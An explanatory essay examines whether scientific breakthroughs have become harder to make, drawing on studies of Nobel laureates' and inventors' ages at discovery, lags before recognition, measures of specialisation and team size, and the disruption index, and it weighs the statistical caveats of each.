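# Later Breakthroughs, Narrower Specialists and Larger Teams: Are Major Scientific Advances Getting Harder to Make?

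## The question and the measures used to answer it

The average age at which people made major scientific discoveries rose over the twentieth century. In *Age and Great Invention*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) estimated the increase at about six years for both Nobel laureates and notable inventors. Researchers also began working in larger teams and, by some measures, each knew a narrower part of their field. People who study these trends disagree about what caused them, and about whether they show that breakthroughs have become harder to achieve or only that the scientific workforce is older and careers advance more slowly.

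### Three meanings of "harder"

People disagree partly because "harder" has several meanings. It can mean that each advance takes more researchers, money or working years. Economists measure this with research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it. "Harder" can also mean that each person needs more years of preparation before contributing anything new, or that the world gets fewer major advances in total, or smaller ones.

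A field can produce more major advances each year even as its research productivity falls. Suppose 100 researchers make 10 major advances a year and, decades later, 1,000 researchers make 20. The number of advances per year has doubled, but each one now takes 50 researcher-years instead of 10, so research productivity has fallen by four-fifths.

Preparation can change independently of both. If scientists start research at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, each works 35 years instead of 40. If the extra training makes them about 14% more productive per year, their lifetime output stays the same and effort per advance, counted in working years, falls. In physics, preparation got shorter during a period of great discoveries. Jones found that the ages at which physicists finished their doctorates and did their prize-winning work both fell early in the twentieth century. The age at prize-winning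 work was lowest in the late 1920s, as quantum mechanics became established.

Longer preparation can still increase the effort each advance takes. Jones estimates that the typical research and development worker contributed about 30% as much to productivity growth in the early 2000s as at the start of the twentieth century, and that late starts in research could account for nearly half of that decline. Even if he is right, more than half of the decline needs another explanation. A rise in the age of discovery is therefore stronger evidence about preparation than about effort, and it does not show how many discoveries there were.

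### Age at the work and age at the prize

News reports usually give a laureate's award age, which is their age on the day the prize is announced. The achievement age is their age when they did the prize-winning work, and the recognition lag is the number of years between the work and the prize. The award age is the sum of the achievement age and the recognition lag.

The 2025 physics prize shows how far apart they can be. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* (2025), John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won it for experiments of 1984 and 1985 on a superconducting electrical circuit. Current in such a circuit flows without resistance. The three men showed that the charged particles in it, taken together, behaved like one quantum particle, in a device large enough to hold in the hand. Counting from 1985 gives these ages:

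| Laureate | Born | Achievement age (1985) | Recognition lag | Award age (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Clarke | 1942 | 43 | 40 years | 83 |
| Michel Devoret | 1953 | 32 | 40 years | 72 |
| John Martinis | 1958 | 27 | 40 years | 67 |

The average award age is 74 and the average achievement age is 34, so award age alone would give a misleading picture of how old physicists are when they make major discoveries. Martinis was a doctoral student at the time of the work, Devoret a postdoctoral researcher and Clarke the head of their laboratory at Berkeley, according to the Academy's longer *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* (2025). One discovery therefore yields three achievement ages spanning 16 years, and an average over laureates partly reflects how often prizes go to students as well as professors.

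The measures also depend on which year is chosen as the date of the work. The Berkeley group published a paper in 1984 on how the circuit responded to microwaves, then two in 1985 that reported the effects named in the prize citation. Using 1984 would make everyone a year younger. In a study of 547 laureates, Jones could assign a single year of achievement in 75% of cases and otherwise used the middle of the period that the prize covered. Using the first or last year instead barely changed his trends, but the choice can still badly distort individual cases. Peter Higgs and François Englert shared the 2013 physics prize for predicting in the 1960s a particle that experimenters found only in 2012. Their recognition lag is about half a century if measured from the prediction and one year if measured from its confirmation.

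The distinction between age at the award and age at the achievement matters because the lag between them has grown. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues calculated in *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) that about 11% of physics prizes before 1940 went to work more than 20 years old, against about 60% after 1985. In physiology or medicine the share rose from 24% to 49%. The average age at the award can therefore rise even if the age at the achievement does not. Akst reports in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* that Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor found roughly this in medicine. Laureates of 1983–2015 were on average 7.6 years older at the award than those of 1950–1982, but about the same age when they did the work.

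A longer lag between a discovery and its prize could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, so prize committees choose older work because less recent work deserves the honour. It could also mean that good work is accumulating faster than the committees can reward it, since no more than two discoveries can share a prize. Becattini and colleagues prefer the first explanation, but the lag alone is consistent with both.

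### How to tell whether someone is a specialist

Breadth of expertise is how much of a field's underlying knowledge one person masters, and specialisation is a fall in that breadth. Researchers cannot observe breadth directly, so they infer it from what people publish or patent.

One way to measure specialisation is to track how often inventors and scientists switch fields. Jones used United States patents from 1975 to 2000 to measure how likely inventors were to change technological area from one patent to the next. This likelihood fell substantially over the period, which he interprets as growing specialisation. For scientific papers, researchers often use software to sort publications into clusters and count a switch whenever two consecutive papers by the same person fall into different clusters. Others compare the journals cited in a new paper with those its author cited before, and treat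 low similarity as a change of topic.

The other common approach measures spread. Take the share *p* of a researcher's papers that falls in each topic and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over all topics. Someone with ten papers on one topic scores 0. Nine papers on one topic and one on another give about 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and an even split gives 0.69. A lower score means a more specialised researcher. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes one application, in which Kim and colleagues scored the staff of a public university system across 19 broad subjects.

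These measures agree only loosely. *Measuring Scientific Broadness* (2018) compared an entropy score based on inferred topics with a simpler score based on the subject categories of the preprint server arXiv, and found a correlation of 0.45 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation with a third measure, which captures how far an author's mix of categories departs from the average author's, was only −0.195. Both correlations have the expected sign, since the third measure rises with specialisation, but scores this loosely related will often disagree about which of two scientists is broader.

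The ranking of disciplines also depends on the measure used. In *Specialization vs diversification in research activities*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018) scored scientists on the extent and intensity of their diversification and on how closely related their topics were. Mathematicians scored lowest on extent, and earth scientists scored lowest on intensity.

The measures can even disagree about the direction of change, which complicates the claim that scientists have narrowed. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) reports that scientists used to stay with one topic for a long time before moving to another, but now tend to work on several at once. That is hard to reconcile with the patent record, unless inventors and scientists have changed in different ways or the two methods define topics very differently. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth*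 (2026) found that the range of topics in a paper narrowed in engineering, medicine, physics and the social sciences. The range of work that papers cite showed no clear decline, so scientists may still be reading widely even though each paper covers a narrower range of topics.

Some of this trouble is probably unavoidable. Every measure of topic switching depends on how finely science is divided into topics, so a move from one protein to another counts as a switch under a fine division but not under a coarse one. Joint authorship can make a narrow specialist look broad, because papers written with varied collaborators will cover varied topics. Scientists also know about subjects they never publish on. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn worked almost exclusively on one family of molecules until he won a Nobel Prize for that work in 1987. *Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020)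 shows that over the next ten years he worked mainly on self-assembling molecules, a subject on which he had published nothing before the prize. His earlier papers would have marked him as a specialist, which was accurate about his output but perhaps understated what he was able to do.

### Counting the team

Team size looks simpler to measure, since researchers count the authors on a paper or the inventors on a patent. Jones reports that the number of inventors per patent grew by more than 10% a decade.

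The count gives a colleague who lent a sample the same weight as one who spent four years on the experiment, and it leaves out an unlisted technician. It also depends on which paper is chosen. The Berkeley group's 1984 paper has four authors, including Daniel Esteve, who did not share the prize. Its two 1985 papers have three authors each, and its 1988 review has five. A database that links each prize to one paper could record any of these numbers.

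Nobel Prizes also introduce a distortion, because each science prize can go to at most three people. Li and colleagues compared laureates' prize-winning papers with those they published immediately before and after. About 61% of the prize-winning papers had fewer than three authors, compared with 53% of the others. The same test with each laureate's most cited remaining paper showed no statistically significant difference. This pattern is consistent with the prize favouring work that can be clearly credited to a few people, although Li and colleagues note that small teams may simply produce more original work. Under either explanation, prize-winning papers are a poor guide to the usual size of scientific teams.

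Jones also uses team size as an indirect measure of specialisation, reasoning that people who each know less need more partners. This is plausible, but teams also grow because equipment costs more or because long-distance collaboration has become easier. Showing that specialisation causes larger teams requires a separate measure of specialisation, because otherwise the argument is circular.

### The disruption index

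Ages, topics and author counts describe the people who do research, while the disruption index, or CD index, is meant to measure how a piece of work affected its field. It is based on whether later researchers kept citing the sources the work built on or cited the work instead.

To calculate it, collect every later paper that cites the work, its sources or both. A paper that cites the work and none of its sources counts +1. One that cites the work together with at least one source counts −1, and one that cites only the sources counts 0. The index is the average:

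D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but not its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the sources. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose that of ten later papers, six cite only the work, two cite both the work and its sources, and two cite only the sources. Then D = (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, and the work counts as disruptive because most of the papers that cite it don't also cite its sources. If instead two papers cited only the work and six cited both, D would be −0.4, and the work would count as consolidating existing knowledge.

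The index has several weaknesses. If 30 more papers appear that cite only the sources, the first score drops from 0.4 to 4/40, or 0.1, even though use of the work itself hasn't changed. A work that builds on very popular sources therefore tends to score near zero, whatever its merits. The score also depends on how long one waits for citations and on citation habits, since authors who write longer reference lists are more likely to cite a work and its sources together. The index doesn't measure importance, either. An experiment that confirms a famous prediction may be a major advance, but later authors have good reason to cite the prediction too, which lowers the experiment's score. These weaknesses matter because researchers dispute whether average disruption has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century.

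### Four readings of the trends

Researchers explain the later ages, narrower expertise and larger teams in four main ways, and more than one may be right.

- The trends partly reflect who is in the sample, because an older population of scientists will produce older discoverers even if nothing about discovery has changed.
- Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the knowledge frontier, the point beyond which nothing is yet known, and so studies longer or specialises more narrowly: this is the "burden of knowledge" that Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, proposed.
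- Good ideas have become costlier to find, because scientists made the easier discoveries first, a hypothesis that economists call fishing out.
- Careers and funding hold scientists back, through long apprenticeships and grants that reach them late.

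## How the age of prize-winning work has changed

Researchers who studied creative careers long assumed that each field has a fixed age of peak creativity. This line of work began in the nineteenth century, and Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953) is one of its standard references. In Jones's summary of the pattern described by Lehman and his successors, output rises steeply through a researcher's twenties and thirties, peaks in the late thirties or early forties, and then declines slowly. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton noted in 1973 that many eminent scientists put the peak even earlier. The physicist Paul Dirac, who made a major contribution at 26, wrote a verse saying that a physicist past thirty was better off dead.

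In a 1993 study of Nobel laureates, Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin were among those who found that physicists made their discoveries younger than chemists and medical scientists did. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, got the same result when they averaged over all prizes up to 2008. The mean achievement age was 37.2 for physicists, 39.9 for laureates in medicine and 40.2 for chemists. But an average over a whole century can't show changes within it. When Jones and Weinberg sorted the laureates by the date of their work, they found that the changes over time were much larger than the differences between fields.

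### Laureates and inventors

Jones had already found a rise in age in a study of the 547 winners of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics up to 2003, and 286 inventors whom two almanacs of technology credit with a notable advance in the twentieth century. The inventors include Leo Baekeland, who made the plastic Bakelite, Frank Whittle, who developed the jet engine, and Virginia Apgar, who devised the health score that doctors give newborns.

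The almanacs list advances by year, so Jones used the year listed. He dated the work of all but three laureates, using the Nobel Foundation's biographies and, where those were unclear, reference books.

The data on inventors provide a check on the data on laureates. Nobel committees might have changed their tastes over the century, for example by coming to prefer lifetime achievement, and that alone could have raised the ages of the people they chose. Almanac compilers chose the inventors, and there is no obvious reason why their tastes should have changed in the same direction. Only 7% of the people in the data appear in both groups, yet the average ages are almost the same (38.6 for laureates and 39.0 for inventors), as is the spread of ages.

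To measure the trend, Jones fitted a straight line to the ages in each group:

age = α + β × (year of achievement) + controls + error

The slope β is the number of years the achievement age rose per calendar year, though he reported it per century. The controls allow each field, and then each country of birth, to have its own average age. The table gives his estimates, with 95% margins calculated from his standard errors.

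| Controls | Laureates: rise per century | Inventors: rise per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years (± 2.7) | 4.9 years (± 4.5) |
| Field | 6.3 years (± 2.7) | 6.6 years (± 5.1) |
| Field and country of birth | 7.8 years (± 3.0) | 8.2 years (± 6.4) |

All six estimates differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain, although the raw trend for inventors only just does.

Jones attributes the steeper trend with controls to a shift in the mix of winners towards fields and countries in which people make their discoveries younger. Suppose that over the century the average achievement age rises from 36 to 44 in country A and from 40 to 48 in country B. If B wins all the prizes at the start and A wins them all at the end, the overall average rises from 40 to 44, which is only four years, even though the average within each country rose by eight.

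Heinze, Jappe and Pithan (2019), in *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership*, traced where laureates trained and worked, and found that North America overtook Europe between the 1940s and the 1960s. Roughly three-quarters of the laureates who received their prizes from the 1970s to the 1990s had done the prize-winning work in North America. Jones also looked at American-born laureates and inventors separately, which removes the problem of a changing mix of countries. Among these 294 people, the age at achievement rose by 8.2 years a century, close to the estimates with full controls.

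The raw average age at which winners did their prize-winning work rose by five or six years. The estimate of about eight years is a better guide to the change among scientists in a given field and country, though part of that rise is due to an older population.

### The change within each field

Jones and Weinberg left out the economists and inventors and extended the data through the 2008 prizes. That gave them 525 laureates: 182 in physics, 153 in chemistry and 190 in medicine. They compared laureates who did their prize-winning work before 1905 with those who did it after 1985.

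| Field | Mean achievement age, work before 1905 | Mean achievement age, work after 1985 | Rise | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 years | 6 to 21 years |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 years | 4 to 16 years |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 years | 1 to 14 years |

The order of the fields also changed. In the early period, chemists were the youngest when they did their prize-winning work and laureates in medicine were the oldest. In the late period, laureates in medicine were the youngest and physicists the oldest, although physicists were the youngest over the whole century. Estimates of a field's supposed natural age of creativity therefore depend on the decades studied.

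The intervals in the table's last column are calculated from Jones and Weinberg's standard errors, and they are wide because the late groups are small. If ages varied as much after 1985 as over the whole century, the standard errors imply that these groups contain only about nine physicists, twelve chemists and eight laureates in medicine. The comparison is good evidence that achievement ages rose in physics and chemistry, but weaker evidence for medicine, where the true rise could be as little as a year. It doesn't show whether ages rose more in physics than in chemistry.

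These rises are larger than the six to eight years that Jones found, partly because the methods differ. He fitted one straight line to every achievement in the century, whereas the table compares only its beginning and end. The difference matters a lot in physics, where achievement ages fell in the early decades before rising, and a straight line averages the two trends. The two studies also draw on largely the same laureates, so their agreement that ages rose shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

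The average age can rise because there are fewer young achievers or more old ones, so Jones and Weinberg also tracked the share of laureates who did their prize-winning work before 30 and before 40. Before 1905, 60% of laureates in physics, 63% in medicine and 69% in chemistry had done it before 40, and about a fifth had done it before 30.

The figures for later years come from smooth curves fitted to the shares in each field. By 2000, the share of prizewinners who did their winning work before age 30 had fallen almost to zero in all three fields. The share who did it by 40 had fallen to 19% in physics, after a temporary rise during the quantum revolution, and was close to zero in chemistry.

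In medicine, the share of prize-winning work done by age 40 showed no substantial trend. The youngest achievers became rare in this field too, but people in their thirties seem to have stayed about as common. This fits Redelmeier and Naylor's finding that medical laureates of recent decades did their work at about the same age as those of 1950 to 1982. Much of the rise in age in medicine, if it is real, may have come before then.

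The figures for 2000 are uncertain because they come from the end of a fitted curve, which is based on few laureates there, since little work from the late 1990s had won a prize by 2008. The data contained hardly any recent examples, which is why the value for chemists under 40 is near zero, so it doesn't show that young chemists had stopped making great discoveries.

### Most of the variation is between individuals

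Jones and Weinberg also asked how much of the variation in achievement ages could be explained by a laureate's field and how much by the date of the work. Someone who guessed the average age for every laureate would typically be wrong by about nine years, judging by the spread in the data. Statisticians measure such errors by their variance, the average of the squared errors, and then see how far extra information, such as the field or date, reduces it.

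Fixed differences between fields, which earlier researchers had concentrated on, explain 2.48% of the variance in the age at which laureates did their prize-winning work. When each field's average age can also change over time, as in the fitted curves, the share explained rises to 12.33%, about five times as much. Most of the explained variance therefore comes from changes within fields.

Both shares are small, though. Reducing the variance by 12.33% shrinks the typical error from about nine years to about eight and a half. The remaining variation, at least 85% of the total, reflects differences between individuals and any mistakes in dating their work. In Jones's data, across both groups and the whole century, 42% of the achievements came in people's thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50, while only 7% came at 26 or younger.

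Some of these individual differences are predictable. Jones and Weinberg classified each achievement by whether it had an important theoretical component, and recorded when each laureate finished their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate. Theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier than laureates whose work was empirical. For each additional year of age at the doctorate, laureates did the work about 0.3 years later. On these estimates, a theorist who finished a doctorate at 25 would do the work at about 35, and an experimenter who finished at 30 would do it at about 41.

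A shift away from theory can't fully explain the later rise in the age at which physicists did their prize-winning work, even though theorists tended to do theirs younger than experimenters. When Jones and Weinberg looked at the two groups separately, they found the rise in both.

The date of a discovery is only weakly linked to the laureate's age at the time, so the trend is a limited guide to any particular career. An eight-year rise in the average is large for a population of scientists, but it is smaller than the typical age difference between two laureates. A discovery at 30 would be unusual today, but it would not be evidence against the trend.

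### Later sets of laureates

Li, Yin and colleagues (2019) compiled one of several newer records, described in *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*. It covers 545 of the 590 people who won science prizes up to 2016. Unlike Jones and Weinberg, they dated the work by finding the papers that described it, mostly through the references in each laureate's Nobel lecture. They identified 874 prize-winning papers.

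The laureates' mean age when those papers were published was 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine. Each figure is within two years of Jones and Weinberg's average for the same field, which suggests that using biographies or publication dates makes little difference overall. But these averages, like the ones behind the older belief in fixed ages, cover the entire history of the prizes, so they can't show whether the age has risen over time.

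Rasmus Bjørk of the Technical University of Denmark studied recent winners, using the background documents published with each prize to identify their most relevant papers. Chemistry World reports that the 46 chemists honoured since 2000 did their prize-winning work at an average age of 46.5, the 61 physicists honoured since 1995 at 42, and the 30 laureates in medicine honoured since 2006 at 45.1. The average across all 137 is about 44. The magazine compares these results with an earlier analysis of the winners of 1901 to 1950, who did their work at 35.4 on average, and the chemists among them at 38.3. The average age rose by almost nine years overall and about eight for chemists, although some of the rise may be due to differences in how the two analyses dated the work.

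Bjørk found that physicists did their prize-winning work at the youngest age of the three groups, 42, while Jones and Weinberg found that they did it at the oldest, 50.3. The most likely reason is that Bjørk grouped laureates by the year of the prize, while Jones and Weinberg grouped them by the year of the work. Bjørk's physicists waited an average of 23.5 years for the prize, so many of them did their work in the 1970s and 1980s. Jones and Weinberg's late group includes only people who did their work after 1985 and won by 2008, which leaves out anyone who waited longer. That group has perhaps nine people, so chance could also explain some of the gap. Prize-winning physicists clearly make their discoveries at an older age than they did in the 1930s, but the evidence that they are now older than other laureates at the time of discovery looks weak.

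Heinze and colleagues checked Jones and Weinberg's dates for the prize-winning work and extended them to 2017, bringing the total to 599 laureates. They used the dates to study geography and did not estimate a new age trend. They mention a rise in age of about ten years over the twentieth century, but this is a citation of the 2011 result and not independent evidence.

### The newest laureates

The latest prizes give mixed evidence about the trend. The 2025 physics laureates did their work at 43, 32 and 27, which seems to suggest that young discoverers are becoming more common again, but the physics and chemistry laureates of 2026 suggest the opposite.

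Francis Halzen, who was born in 1944 (ETV Bharat, *Nobel Prize In Physics 2026 Awarded To Francis Halzen*, 2026), won the 2026 physics prize. In 1988 he sketched how to use Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos, particles that almost never interact with matter (Fattaruso, *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*, 2026). That idea led to the IceCube observatory, which first detected high-energy neutrinos from the distant universe in 2013. The prize citation covers both his contributions to the observatory and the discovery (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026*, 2026), so the prize-winning work could be dated to either 1988 or 2013.

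Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the 2026 chemistry prize for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) dates Kagan's decisive step to 1986. It reports that in 1995 Soai described a reaction that could potentially yield only one form, and that in 2003 he presented one that did.

| Laureate | Born | Year of the work | Achievement age | Award age (2026) |
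|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Halzen | 1944 | 1988 or 2013 | 44 or 69 | 82 |
| Henri Kagan | 1930 | 1986 | 56 | 96 |
| Kenso Soai | 1950 | 1995 or 2003 | 45 or 53 | 76 |

The average achievement age of these three and the 2025 physicists is about 41 with the earlier dates for Halzen and Soai, and almost 47 with the later ones. The choice of dates for two people changes the average by more than five years, about as much as the raw trend did in a century. Jones's rule of taking the middle of the period would put the average at 44.

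Even with perfect dates, three years of prizes would be far too few to detect a trend of eight years a century, which would change the average age by only about a quarter of a year in that time. Each prize has at most three winners, so three years yield no more than 27 science laureates. If achievement ages have a standard deviation of about nine years, the average for 27 laureates has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 years either way. A decade of prizes, with at most 90 laureates, would still have a margin of nearly two years, against an expected change of less than one.

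The physics and chemistry laureates above did their work between the mid-1980s and 2013, so their ages are not evidence about scientists in the 2020s. They belong in the record for the earlier decades, where they can change the averages considerably. If Jones and Weinberg's late period included about nine physicists, adding the three 2025 winners, whose work dates from the very start of that period, would lower the group's average age from 50.3 to about 46. Adding Halzen as well, at 69, would raise it to 48.

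## The view that the trend partly reflects who is counted

A sceptic can accept every published figure on laureates' ages and still doubt that great discoveries now come later in life. No complete list of major advances and their discoverers' ages exists, so researchers use lists of people chosen by a prize committee or an almanac compiler, and the conditions of that choice changed over the century. Scientists as a group grew older, so more of the candidates were old. Committees waited longer before giving prizes, which affected who was still alive to receive one. Teams grew while the limit of three winners stayed, so committees had more say over whose ages were recorded. The lists are also small, with a few hundred laureates used to represent all of science.

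### An older population

Jones built a statistical model to separate the effect of an ageing population from changes in what people of a given age achieve. It relies on innovation potential, which is how likely a person of a given age is to produce a great advance, relative to people of other ages. He compares the process to drawing names from a box in which abler or harder-working people have more slips. The chance that an advance made in year *t* came from someone aged *a* is

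P(*a*, *t*) = *p*(*a*, *t*) · *x*(*a*, *t*) / Σ *p*(*b*, *t*) · *x*(*b*, *t*)

where *p* is the share of the population at a given age, *x* is the average innovation potential at that age, and the sum runs over all ages *b*.

Suppose every scientist is either 30 or 50. At first 60% are 30, and a 30-year-old has twice the potential of a 50-year-old. Multiplying each group's share of scientists by its potential gives a weight of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the younger group and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the older, so 30-year-olds make 1.2/1.6 = 75% of the advances, and the average age at an advance is 35. If the population ages until only 40% are 30, the weights become 0.8 and 0.6, the younger group's share of advances drops to 57%, and the average age rises to 38.6, although neither group's potential has changed. If the potential of 30-year-olds also halves, the average reaches 42.

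| Average age at an advance | 30-year-olds have twice the potential | Equal potential |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of scientists are 30 | 35 | 38 |
| 40% of scientists are 30 | 38.6 | 42 |

Ageing accounts for 3.6 years of the total seven-year rise if the population changes first, and for 4 years if potential changes first. Jones used 1950 as the reference year for both calculations.

Jones needed the population's age distribution in each year to apply the model. He had this for the United States from census records, so his main estimates cover the 294 American-born laureates and inventors. He ran the model with three populations: all Americans, people in work, and scientists and engineers. The last group is the most relevant, but his sample of the 1900 census contained only 56 of them. Counting people by occupation also leaves out students, which would have made longer training look like a shortage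 of young people instead of a fall in what they produced. Jones therefore estimated the number of students from the number of scientists and engineers who were ten years older a decade later.

He described innovation potential as the product of two S-shaped curves. The falling curve covers the decline later in life. The rising curve gives the share of people who have begun active research by age *a*:

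*L*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − μ)/ω))

Here μ is the average age at which the active career begins and ω measures how much that age varies. Jones let both curves shift over the century and looked for the values that made the observed ages most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

The start of the active career, μ, rose from about age 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000. With his estimate of 2.4 years for ω, roughly 70% of people would have been active by age 25 in 1900, but only 8% in 2000. By age 40 the shares were nearly equal, at over 99% and 98%. The decline later in life hardly shifted, so innovators lost productive years at the beginning of their careers and gained none after middle age. The age of greatest potential rose from around 30 to nearly 40.

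The change in potential raises the average achievement age by about five years if the population is held at its 1950 ages. The ageing of the population raises it by about three years if potential is held at its 1950 level. On this estimate, ageing accounts for some 40% of the eight-year rise. Jones notes that much of this effect came in the first two-thirds of the century, and that the baby boom then slowed the ageing of the workforce and even reversed it in the 1970s and 1980s. His estimates stop before the baby boomers reached their sixties, when ageing may have become important again.

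The split is approximate. Jones gives no margin of error for it, and the eight-year shift in the start of the career has a 95% margin of five to seven years either way, depending on the population used. When he also allowed the spread of each curve to change over time, the shift shrank to about six years. With scientists and engineers as the population, it was no longer clearly different from zero (p = 0.10). In the same version, the estimated movement of the falling curve was one to three years a century, with standard errors of three to seven years, so a modest gain at older ages remains possible.

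Population ageing alone cannot easily explain the trend in physics. Jones and Weinberg estimate that the share of prize-winning physics done by the age of 30 rose to a peak of 31% in 1923, and the share done by 40 to a peak of 78% in 1934, while the general population was getting older. A sceptic could reply that a fast-growing field recruits many young people, so physicists may have been getting younger as the population aged. We can't check this with Jones's census categories because they group physicists with other scientists and engineers. Jones and Weinberg compared the laureates of all three fields with population data and concluded that demographic change does not explain the decline in early achievement.

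### Longer waits for the prize

Alfred Nobel specified in his will that the prizes should go to work from the preceding year, but committees stopped doing that long ago. Lindahl, in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*, points to a year when the physics, chemistry and medicine prizes all honoured work at least 15 or 20 years old. Heinze and colleagues summarise earlier studies that put the average delay before recognition at 10 years in the 1920s and about 25 in the 2000s.

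Becattini and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the lags in each field and found growth of 1.2% a year in physics and 0.8% a year in chemistry and in medicine. At those rates the lag doubles in about 58 years in physics and 87 years in the other two. They also extended the curves for award age to 2100, and in the Physics Today version they warn that by then most potential laureates in physics and chemistry would die before they could win. But committees choose living people, so they would pick more of those who had made their discoveries young, and the rise in award age would have to slow.

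Becattini and colleagues base their view that great discoveries have become rarer on the difference between physics and medicine. They argue that longer training, longer lives and a larger scientific workforce should affect all fields about equally, and so can't explain why the wait grew faster in physics. But the contrast between the fields depends on the cut-off. They also counted prizes for work no more than ten years old:

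| Share of prizes within 10 years of the discovery | Before 1940 | After 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% |

Quick recognition became rare in every field, with the largest proportional drop in medicine. The wait also depends on the kind of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) distinguishes unexpected discoveries, in which scientists noticed that something existed before they understood what it was, from those in which they knew what they were looking for. Committees took more than twice as long to reward the unexpected ones. A larger share of unexpected discoveries could therefore lengthen the average wait even if great discoveries were as frequent as before.

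None of this directly raises the achievement age. For example, Akst reports that Redelmeier and Naylor compared 79 earlier medicine laureates with 75 recent ones, using each laureate's five most cited papers, and found a clear rise only in the award age.

That is good evidence that the delay explains most of the change in award age in medicine, but weak evidence that the achievement age did not change. The two groups received their prizes about 33 years apart on average, but because the wait grew, their discoveries were only about 25 years apart. A trend of eight years a century would raise the achievement age by two years over those 25 years. If achievement ages vary by about nine years, as they do among laureates generally, a comparison of groups this small has a margin of error of nearly three years either way. Redelmeier and Naylor could therefore have obtained the same result whether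 or not the age was rising at the usual rate.

### People missing from the list

A longer wait can still distort achievement ages by changing who is on the list of laureates. Someone who made a great discovery in 1995 at the age of 28 may still be waiting for the prize. If young discoverers wait longer than old ones, the laureates for recent work will be older, on average, than everyone who deserves a prize for it, and their average age will fall as later prizes fill the gaps. The three physicists who won in 2025 for work of the mid-1980s lower the average for their period in this way. If everyone waits equally long, the missing prizes make the average less certain but don't push it up or down.

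Some scientists who make discoveries late in life go uncounted because they die before they can win a prize. Oswald Avery was near the end of his career when he showed in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. According to American Heritage, the institute that awards the medicine prize later expressed regret that he had died before doubts about his work ended. The rule against posthumous prizes has had few exceptions. One, mentioned in Scientific American, was Ralph Steinman, who received a share of the 2011 medicine prize because the committee didn't know that he had died three days before the announcement. A person who makes a discovery at 60 must live to 70 to receive a prize if the wait is ten years, and to 85 if it is 25 years. In Jones's data, innovators born between 1900 and 1910 died at 80 on average.

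Deaths before the award lower the average achievement age on the list, while leaving out people who are still waiting for the prize can raise it. These effects don't necessarily cancel out in a comparison over time. Suppose that in one year 12 people make prize-worthy discoveries at age 30 and 12 others do so at 60. Each decade the committee honours three people from each group, but everyone in the older group dies at 80. After 20 years the list has six people from each group, and their average achievement age is 45, the same as for all 24 discoverers. After 40 years it has all 12 of the younger group but still only six of the older, and the average has dropped to 40. A researcher who compared a complete list for an early period with a list for a later period compiled only 20 years after the discoveries would find a rise of five years, even if the ages at which people made discoveries hadn't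 changed.

The distortion in the real data is probably smaller. Before 1940 about half of all prizes came within ten years of the work, so fewer scientists who did their winning work late in life can have died before being honored. As the century went on, longer lives also let more of them survive to collect their prizes, which would raise the recorded ages, while longer waits had the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect was larger. A researcher could measure the effect of prizes not yet awarded by comparing, for example, the 1975 list of laureates for work done in the 1950s with today's list. Jones does not report such a check.

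### When in a career the best work comes

Knowing when scientists do their best work, as judged without prize committees, helps to test for the effect of deaths. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) used the publication records of thousands of scientists in seven disciplines to study this. For each scientist, they found the paper with the most citations in its first ten years and noted where it fell in the sequence of that person's publications.

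A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. This pattern, known as the random-impact rule, held across disciplines, career lengths and decades, and for people who worked alone as well as in teams. The physicist Frank Wilczek won his Nobel Prize for the first paper he published. The chemist John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

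The rule is consistent with the old observation that scientists peak early. Most people in the study published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first, but the same pattern appeared when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers and left the publication dates alone. Scientists tend to have their greatest success in the years when they publish most, because each paper has about the same chance of being their best.

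Li and colleagues applied the comparison to Nobel laureates, which is the closest thing to a published test of whether deaths distort the record. Among the papers laureates published before their award, the prize-winning ones tended to come early, contrary to the rule. When the researchers removed those papers, each laureate's three most cited remaining papers could fall anywhere in the sequence. Li and colleagues suggest that laureates look like early achievers partly because people who did great work early were more likely to live long enough to receive the prize.

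The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Li and colleagues stopped each sequence at the award, and the average recognition lag in their dataset was about 17 years. Most laureates published many papers in that time, which puts the prize-winning paper towards the front of the sequence even if nobody died before being recognized. The test also treats the century as a whole, whereas the bias towards early work would have to change over time to produce a trend. A steady bias would make laureates look too young in every period.

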